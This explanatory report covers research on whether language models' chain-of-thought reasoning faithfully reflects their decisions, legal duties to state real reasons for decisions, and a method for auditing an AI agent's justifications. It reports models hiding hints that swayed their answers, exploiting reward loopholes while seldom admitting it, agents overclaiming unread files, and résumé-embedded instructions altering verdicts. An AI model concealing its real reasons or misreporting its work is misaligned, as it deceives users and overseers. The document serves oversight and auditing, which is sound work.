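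In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared these models' reasoning text with the final answers they show users. Of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, 32.4% had hint-related words in both the reasoning and the final answer, 55.4% only in the reasoning, 0.5% only in the final answer and 11.8% in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had such words in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases, but never in its final answer.

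The gap is probably real, but these figures are rough. Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a reasoning text of several thousand tokens may well contain for other reasons. A model might also have given some of the hinted answers without the hint. Still, a user who reads only the final answer learns much less about the hint than someone who reads the reasoning.

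Asking models to be more open has not made their reports reliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models, which mentioned hints in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for a Qwen model with very few trials. The trials include ones where the hint made no difference, so the figure does not measure how often models disclose hints that influenced them. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning had no significant effect. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but with the same instruction they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none.

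Mehta identified reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a reply like "I notice no hints" might have counted as a false report. The same problem could have inflated the 100% figure. Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies in the ordinary condition were yes. Mehta takes this as evidence that models deliberately leave hints out, but a yes does not show that the model had noticed the hint the first time, because the follow-up question drew attention to the hint and the model could reread the original question.

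### Changing the text and looking inside the model

The hint test can detect only influences that researchers have planted, and it doesn't check whether the rest of an explanation is true. Researchers have developed several other tests, each with its own limitations.

| Test | Procedure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Add a cue, keep the answers it changed, and look for a mention of it | A planted decisive factor that the text omits | Other influences, and false statements elsewhere in the text |
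| Corruption | Cut the text, replace it or add a mistake, then get a new answer | Text that the answer doesn't depend on | Text that affects the answer but misdescribes how |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget what one step states, then ask again | Steps whose content the model didn't need | Influences that the text never mentions |
| Counterfactual | Change a factor that the text calls decisive, then ask again | A factor that is not really decisive | A false account of the process that still predicts the answers |
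| Internal activity | Trace the computation and compare it with the text | A described method that the model did not use | Anything the tracing tools fail to capture |

Lanham and colleagues introduced corruption tests for Claude models in 2023. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions. A researcher can cut off the model's written reasoning before it reaches an answer, insert a mistake and let the model continue, replace all of the reasoning with dots, or paraphrase its first part. If the model relies on the written reasoning, the first three changes should alter its answer, but the paraphrase should not, because it keeps the meaning. Sun and colleagues score each test by how far the probability of the original answer falls. If it drops from 90% to 30% when dots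 replace the reasoning, the score is 0.6.

A low faithfulness score may only mean that the question was easy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-examines work by Lanham and colleagues, reports that they found a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger models did. As its title suggests, a more capable model may score as less faithful simply because it can answer correctly without the written reasoning. That reasoning could still be a true account of why the answer is right.

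The unlearning test examines knowledge stored in the model. In one question Sun and colleagues used, the model must choose a good way to improve health. The correct option is a spa trip, because rest is good for health. If training the model to forget the step about rest makes it choose another option, its original choice depended on the knowledge in that step.

If a model refuses a loan and gives high repayments as the reason, a tester can run a counterfactual test by lowering the repayments and checking whether the model still refuses. This tests the stated factor directly, but if the applicant's postcode also influenced the decision, the tester would miss it unless they changed the postcode too.

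Only the study of internal activity examines the computation itself. Claude said it had added by carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues traced its internal activity and found that it had not. The behavioural tests would probably have missed this. But tracing captures only part of the computation, so researchers can show particular mismatches more easily than they can confirm that a whole explanation is faithful.

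### The dispute over omission

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model uses a hint and doesn't mention it. Barez and colleagues hold that a faithful chain of thought must not leave out a critical cause. They were responding to the widespread habit of treating chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did this, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

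Zaman and Srivastava reply that explanations omitting a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They ran the hint test on three small models. The hints were a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and black squares marking an answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint. When they replaced these explanations with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In the unlearning test, at least half of the explanations from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that affected the answer.

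This shows that an explanation which omits the hint can still contain something the model used, but not that the omission is harmless. The loan letter that mentioned only repayments would pass such a test even though it left out the postcode. The unlearning test is also lenient, because Zaman and Srivastava count an explanation as faithful if any one of its steps matters.

Their next argument is that a model which leaves out the hint once may mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 responses per question, kept those that followed the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention it. If *c* of *n* responses mention the hint, that chance is

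1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, it came close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With the metadata tags and black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But their measure shows what a model is able to disclose over many attempts, and a reader needs to know what it disclosed in the response they received. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of its responses to a question, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is about 81%. Someone who receives a single response still has a 90% chance of not learning about the hint.

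Zaman and Srivastava also used mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. They found that even text that never mentions the hint can carry some of its effect. So the text was part of the computation, and critics are wrong to dismiss all such reasoning as decoration. But the model that wrote three arguments for the professor's answer would give the same result, because its text would carry the professor's influence while concealing it.

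A different objection is that the hints are easy. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the forum post in which Chen and colleagues summarised their results, points out that a model can take in a simple hint without writing anything. A long plan would be harder to hide, because the model would need to write in order to work it out.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests whether models reveal their use of a clue when they have to write out their reasoning to use it. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues were trivial, while others had to be deciphered, such as an email that said to add 4 to the solution of a brainteaser.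 Among 21,272 responses with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which showing the main steps is enough. METR gives the example of a hypothetical model that receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 and 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This explanation is faithful under the relaxed definition because it shows all the arithmetic, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was complex.

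METR also had another model read the reasoning and judge whether it relied on a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the cases that did and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. However, the task made detection easier than it would often be in practice, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the text contains no real solution. By contrast, a model that refuses a loan because of a postcode can write an ordinary argument about repayments, and it needs no long calculation to take the postcode into account. METR also acknowledges that the unnatural prompt it used to make the models rely on the clues may have led them to mention the clues more often.

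The critics have the better case on the hint test by the prediction standard, because a hint that changed the answer is a decisive factor. A reader who doesn't know about the hint will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the text false or irrelevant. METR's evidence supports relying on a chain of thought mainly where the model could not have done the task without it.

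### Finding the steps that mattered

Even a text that shows all the steps may not show which ones were important. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could identify the important ones. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether the model would still write the same later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, choosing each time which of four sentences had changed the later one when deleted.

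Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI improved accuracy.

One example shows why the task is so hard. In answering a question about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." This depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write something else. Readers might expect the sentence restating the distances to matter more, but the model could still find the distance in the question if that sentence were removed.

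The experiment measures how a sentence influences the next one, which may have no bearing on the answer. In another example, deleting a sentence changed the next one from "16 divided by 4 is 4" to the start of a calculation of 25% of 16, which is also 4. The participants' poor scores therefore show that people cannot predict how a model's wording will change, but are weaker evidence that people misunderstand why the model reached its answer.

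Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the answer directly. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

the chance of that answer with the step − the chance just before it.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in two sentences that read as almost equally important. The first changed nothing. In the second, the model named the coordinates of one point as the possible error. It then found a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

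Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the main set of responses, from a small Qwen model solving mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text. The researchers then trained models for this task and examined the 0.5% of steps that each one ranked as most important. In responses with wrong answers, 55–60% of those steps were consequential, close to the maximum of about 61% that was achievable given random variation in the measurements. In responses with right answers, only 8–16% were, compared with an achievable maximum of about 72%.

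This is stronger evidence than the human study that plain text does not show which steps mattered. But a necessary step can still have an advantage of zero. If a model always works out a needed subtotal, having it continue from just before the subtotal instead of just after makes no difference, because it will write the subtotal anyway. A reader who marks the subtotal as important has understood the argument but has not identified where the model's progress was uncertain.

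Du and colleagues also used their measure to study the effect of a cue. They gave a small model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. With a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The verdict was usually settled before the reasoning began, whether or not the reasoning mentioned the cue.

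### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Training a model to get right answers does not reliably make its reasoning more faithful. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that such training improved faithfulness only a little before the gains levelled off. The researchers also trained models on tasks with loopholes that let them score highly without properly solving the task. The models learned to exploit the loopholes but, according to Young, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

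Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two ways to correct a mismatch between what a model does and what it says. Developers can train the model's descriptions to match its behaviour, or train its behaviour to match its descriptions. In the loan scheme, the lender could start mentioning the postcode in its letters or stop using it in its decisions. Either change would make the letters faithful, but only the second would change who gets a loan.

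Hase and Potts changed how the model describes its reasoning. In their method, a second model reads the first model's stated reasoning for one answer and predicts the first model's answer to an altered question. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites it, for example to state that a cue influenced the answer. Training then favours explanations that lead to correct predictions. This allows a model to keep deferring to professors if it discloses that it does.

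For questions with cues, they scored how well a reader could tell whether the cue had mattered:

score = √(share of real influences caught × share of uninfluenced cases correctly cleared).

A model that attributed its answers to the cue every time would score 0, so the score does not reward the false reports that Mehta's instruction may have produced. Training raised the score by about 35 points and worked better than describing the test to the model or asking it to reason for longer.

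The gains were narrow, however. When the altered questions varied in more general ways, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training on cues that favoured an answer did not help models disclose cues that counted against one. This suggests that the models learned to report a particular kind of influence more than influences in general.

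Sun and colleagues examined whether improvement on one test carries over to others. They had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question, scored the chains on one test, and trained the models to write more like the highest-scoring chain. Training on the unlearning test carried over most reliably, improving scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training on one corruption test improved scores on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, and the average gains were small.

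Some of these goals conflict. After training on the test that inserts mistakes, models did worse on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first test rewards a model for reacting to changes in its text, while the second rewards it for ignoring changes that keep the meaning. A model can become more sensitive to both kinds of change. They left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how researchers identify a mention of the hint. Their gains therefore don't show whether the trained models would disclose a hint that had changed their answer.

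## Legal duties to state the actual reasons for a decision

Like a researcher testing a language model, a judge reviewing a decision may be given reasons other than the ones that produced it. Often the mismatch makes no legal difference. American courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, according to *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, and an appeal court may uphold a judgment that gives the wrong reasons. But a court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

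### Why an agency can't change its reasons in court

That rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers openly bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on the condition that the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established.

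The Supreme Court found no such ban in the earlier cases. The SEC also defended its order by arguing that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its experience justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the SEC could have acted on such considerations, but sent the case back because it would judge the order only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

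Congress had left it to the SEC to judge what was fair to investors, so if the SEC had not made that judgment, the Court could not make it on the SEC's behalf. An appeal court can't take the place of a jury for the same reason. But if a lower court reaches the right result for a wrong legal reason, an appeal court can supply the right one itself. Any valid argument is enough to support a legal conclusion of that kind, so returning the case would be a waste.

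*Chenery* therefore rules out one kind of reconstruction, a new justification that lawyers build after the decision. It does not test whether the original reasons were sincere, so an agency that recorded a plausible pretext at the time would pass.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The law firm Gibson Dunn's 2019 summary, which has the same title as the case, describes this rationale as "reasonable and reasonably explained", but the Court rejected it as a contrived pretext.

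According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross took steps to reinstate the citizenship question a week into the job, with no concern for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. His staff tried to get other agencies to request the data before they turned to the voting rationale. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "the evidence tells a story that does not match the explanation", Courthouse News reported.

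The Court accepted that officials arrive with policy preferences, and that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, so it did not require a full account of Ross's motives. It objected because the only reason Ross gave did not appear to be why he acted.

### The reasons for a refused loan

American lenders must give the people they turn down the actual reasons for the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age, and Regulation B implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, says in its examination manual *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026) that a refusal letter must either state the principal reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

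The reasons must be specific. Under the rule, as BankersOnline reproduces it, a lender may not simply write that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The applicant in the earlier loan example scored 56 and needed 60. A letter containing only those numbers would be true, but it would leave out everything she could act on.

The bureau's official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even when applicants can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review and not from the score sheet.

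The commentary is much less strict about detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

A letter telling the loan applicant "repayments relative to income; postcode" would satisfy the commentary. It names the two decisive factors, both of which the lender actually scored, and the commentary does not require the arithmetic or the two small deductions. A letter citing only the small deductions would break the rule.

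A lender can also violate this duty by stating a reason too broadly. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, but a lender that used some other factor can't just check the closest one, according to the regulation's appendix, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who read the second phrase might get a reference from a finance company, which the lender would ignore.

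The commentary gives lenders more freedom in deciding which factors were the principal ones. It accepts various methods, including two that compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The average can come from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. Some invented averages show how much this choice can matter:

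| Factor | Points she lost | Average loss among those who just passed | Average loss among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Postcode | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Short time in job | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 5 | 4 |

She did 12 points worse than applicants overall on both repayments and postcode. Compared with those who just passed, she did worse only on postcode. A lender using the second comparison could send a letter that mentions only her postcode, even though paying down her debts would also have got her the loan. Both methods can leave out a decisive factor because they identify how she differs from other applicants.

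### Which guidance on algorithms still stands

In 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to machine learning, telling lenders in a circular not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), told lenders that use AI not to rely on the sample checklists if the reasons listed did not match the ones they had actually used.

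The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day, and tells consumer lawyers how to keep using them in litigation.

The duty to give reasons survives because it comes from the regulation, not the circulars. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the notices. The bureau's July 2026 manual still includes the duty. A lender that can't tell which factors its model scored can't describe them accurately, so the main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows from the commentary anyway.

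The 2022 circular may also have a replacement. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03, with much the same message, on 5 May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders. The notice section of the bureau's July manual doesn't mention a new circular, so lenders should look for the official text before relying on Liput's account.

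One of the April changes makes an accurate notice less useful to the applicant. Regulation B no longer imposes liability for disparate impact, where a practice falls more heavily on a protected group even if nobody intended it to. If the applicant learns that her postcode counted against her and that most people who live there belong to one racial group, under the amended regulation she would also need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

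### Explaining a refused phone contract in Vienna

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The CJEU had ruled in 2023 that a credit score produced by one company counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

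Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. A Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she received was untrue, because it suggested that her credit was good.

That court's expert listed what the company should disclose: the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. This would have tested the explanation's fidelity, because a made-up formula would be unlikely to fit a year of scores. It would also have raised the problem of disclosing other people's data.

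According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The ruling comes close to requiring the abstraction that Regulation B permits.

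Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket bar. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (closed-door) procedure. Secrecy can therefore justify an omission from the explanation CK receives, but the company can't use it to keep an official from checking that explanation, though CK would have to trust the official to do so.

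The commentary on Regulation B makes no exception for trade secrets. There is little need for one, because lenders don't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, so they never have to reveal their formulas.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even if a human made the final decision, so it covers some cases that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not. However, it applies only where EU law doesn't already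 provide such a right. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set the right to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the amended Act for the current date.

### Whether stock phrases are enough

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, objected that the Court was only making the SEC "use more words". Later events partly supported his objection. The SEC reconsidered the case and refused the managers again, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* in 1947.

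Credit notices can be even less informative than anything Black had in mind. A lender can send the same few phrases to thousands of people without giving the weight of each factor, the score needed for approval, or even whether a factor counted for or against the applicant. A lender that sends an incorrect notice can also avoid liability if it shows that the error was inadvertent, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors, and that it promptly corrected the mistake.

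Even so, the duties can change outcomes. After the census ruling, the administration dropped the citizenship question. If a denial letter cites a missed payment and the applicant has never missed one, the applicant knows which record to dispute. Lenders also have some reason to be careful, since a court can award punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual lawsuit and, in a class action, up to the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. It is harder to establish how often real notices are accurate. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to measure or publish a disclosure rate, and a single case like CK's shows only that explanations can be wrong.

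A regulator can reject some lenders' rejection letters just by reading them, such as one that says only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A court can likewise read an agency's order and decide whether the grounds in it are lawful. But a letter that cites high repayments doesn't show whether the applicant's postcode also counted. To check, an examiner would need the applicant's score sheet and the averages the lender used to choose its reasons. If nobody can tell which factors the lender's model used by inspecting it, the examiner would have to run it again on altered applications.

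European data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, including information that a company won't show its customers. American lenders must keep the written or recorded information connected with an application for 25 months. The CFPB manual's summary of that rule doesn't mention keeping a working copy of the model. If a lender has replaced its model by the time an applicant complains, the examiner may still have the applicant's score but no way to find out what would have changed it.

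## How to audit an AI system's justification for a consequential action

To find out whether a letter gives the real reasons for a decision, an examiner has to test the system that wrote it. The method is much the same for a refused loan, a rejected job application or an AI agent's request that someone approve a payment.

Take an invented case. A city lets an AI agent, a language model that can open files and use other software, decide applications to its hardship fund. The agent refuses one woman £900 for a new boiler and sends her this letter:

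*We refused your application because your savings of £4,200 would cover the cost. The fund gives priority to households that cannot pay. We checked your bank statement and considered a smaller award.*

The letter makes five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings are £4,200 | Fact | The bank statement |
| The agent checked the statement | Fact about the agent's own work | A log showing that it opened the file before deciding |
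| The fund gives priority to households that cannot pay | Rule | The rules in force that day |
| Her savings led to the refusal | Factor weighed | A different decision when her savings are lower |
| The agent considered a smaller award | Alternative considered | Some trace of that option from before the decision |

The claim about a smaller award is the hardest to confirm. If the agent works out in its chain of thought what £400 would pay for and then rejects the idea, the auditor has some evidence for the claim. If the option appears only in the letter, the auditor should record the claim as unconfirmed. It may still be true, because the agent could have considered the option without writing it down.

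### Checking the facts and the rules

Before testing anything, the auditor should save the version of the model, its instructions, the fund's rules and everything the agent's tools returned, because nobody can repeat the decision without them.

The audit starts with factual claims because they are the easiest to check and because agents often misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The researchers designed these tasks, so the rates in a grants office could be quite different.

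*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with logs of the tools they used. When agents departed from their plans, their reports shifted towards what they had planned. For example, an agent that planned to read a bank statement but skipped it might report having read it. The log has to come from the software that runs the tools, because the agent's notes come from the same process as its report.

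Even an action the agent really took may not establish what the letter claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this problem to agents reporting broader results than their actions support. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for likely errors in code, but kept only the line of output saying that 236 files had been checked. That line doesn't show whether the files had errors. Similarly, the log might show that the grant agent opened a bank statement, but a statement from last year wouldn't establish what the applicant has now.

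The auditor then asks whether the confirmed facts and rules support the decision. If the rules required the agent to ignore savings below £5,000, the letter would fail this check even if it described the agent's reasoning accurately. Software can do part of the work. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes tests of whether every number in an explanation comes from the underlying calculation, whether the contributions add up to the stated estimate, and whether the recommended action is the right one.

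An auditor should check an AI system's justification separately from its decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models screen résumés and tried to change their decisions through requests from unauthorised users or instructions placed in the résumés. In all 93 cases where the decision changed as requested, the justification had a new problem, such as a missing qualification marked as met. The justification also had a new problem in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, and a check of decisions alone would have missed those 8.

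Roy and colleagues recommend recording the evidence, the assessment, any authorised exception and the decision separately. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether a candidate passed because she had the required qualification or because a manager waived it.

### Changing the inputs and repeating the run

To test whether savings led to the refusal, the auditor lowers them to zero and runs the agent again. If the agent still refuses, the letter may have cited a factor that made no difference.

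To find what a letter omits, the auditor has to change details the letter doesn't mention and see whether the decision changes. The auditor should choose these details before reading any letters, so that a plausible explanation doesn't narrow the search. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed factors to test after seeing 30 sample inputs for each task but no decisions. Because almost any edit might change a model's answer, *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each deliberate change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text.

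An agent can also make different decisions when given the same input twice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. The agent's actions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a judgement for which the agent had no written criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an auditor has to measure it for the system being audited.

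Comparing this baseline with the number of reversals after a change can still hide a real effect. Suppose the agent refuses an applicant with probability *p* under her real postcode and *q* under another. The chance that one run of each gives different decisions is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)².

The part in square brackets is the average disagreement between identical runs under the two postcodes. The postcode adds only the square of its effect. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%, the decisions will differ half the time, but 49 of those 50 percentage points come from random variation. An auditor who looked only at the number of reversals would probably miss a postcode penalty of 10 percentage points.

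Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise testing the direction of the reversals. Over many applications, random reversals should go both ways about equally often, whereas a penalty for certain postcodes would mostly turn grants into refusals. To learn about one applicant, the auditor needs many runs under each postcode.

Finally, readers take the prediction test described earlier for new applicants, such as one with the same savings but a different postcode. The readers should include people like the fund's applicants, since language models may ignore the letter, as they ignored explanations in a study by Poché and colleagues. This test can catch a letter whose statements are all true but that misleads readers about how the reasons combine.

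### A worked example with 300 applications

Suppose the auditor takes 300 past applications and runs each one five times with the real postcode and five times with a postcode from another part of the city. For 60 applications, the majority decision changes with the postcode. The postcode appears as a reason in 21 of the 60 letters that the agent originally sent these applicants, so the disclosure rate is 35%.

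With only 60 letters, that figure is imprecise. A Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate *r* among *n* letters, its ends are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *r* = 0.35 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 24% to 48%. It assumes that the 60 letters are like a random sample of those where postcode was decisive.

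The full results might look like this:

| | Letter gives postcode as a reason | Letter does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing postcode reversed the decision | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Changing postcode did not reverse it | 12 | 228 | 240 |

The denominator is 60 because the test showed that postcode was decisive in only 60 of the 300 cases. Dividing 21 by 300 would give 7%, but that figure depends heavily on how often postcode matters. An agent that disclosed the postcode every time it was decisive would still score only 20%. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise count mentions only among reversed decisions.

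In 12 of the other 240 letters, or 5%, the agent blames the postcode without good reason. The auditor needs this figure too, because an agent that blamed the postcode in every letter would have a disclosure rate of 100%.

Someone also has to decide what counts as giving a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues didn't count a response that merely repeated a fact from the application. They used a language model to make this judgement, and its labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

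Some of the 60 reversals may be random. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, taking the majority of five runs removed only 39% of the disagreement between identical runs. The auditor should therefore run two batches of five on each unchanged application and compare their majority decisions. If these differ in 6 of the 300 applications, perhaps six of the 60 reversals were not caused by the change of postcode. If none of the letters for those six mentioned postcode, the disclosure rate among the remaining 54 would be 39%.

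Now suppose changing the postcode had reversed none of the 300 decisions. If postcode were decisive in 1% of applications, the chance of finding no reversals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor could therefore be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. In a fund that decides 20,000 applications a year, postcode could still be decisive in nearly 200 of them.

If instead the postcode reversed 60 decisions and all 60 letters disclosed it, the auditor could rule out a non-disclosure rate above about 5%, because only those 60 letters tested disclosure. Neither result would cover other factors, different kinds of applicants or a later version of the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of one of the company's models, similarly warns that finding no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

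### Where reruns mislead

Changing one factor at a time fails when a decision has two reasons and either would be enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing in the United States. Their assets were above the limit, they owned a home they could live in, and either fact barred them. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That reason was true, but a family that acted on it would be refused again because of the home.

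Rerunning the system while changing one factor at a time would also mislead the auditor. The family is still refused if only its assets are lowered or only the home is removed, so neither factor looks decisive. The best quick check is to change everything the letter cites at once. If the family is still refused however these factors are changed, the letter omits another sufficient reason.

When a decision follows written rules, a program can find every sufficient reason for it. Arunkumar V did this for seven sets of rules, covering computer access and American benefits. In six of them, for at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons, no single correct reason gave the applicant enough information to change the result. A useful explanation had to cite at least one factor from each sufficient reason.

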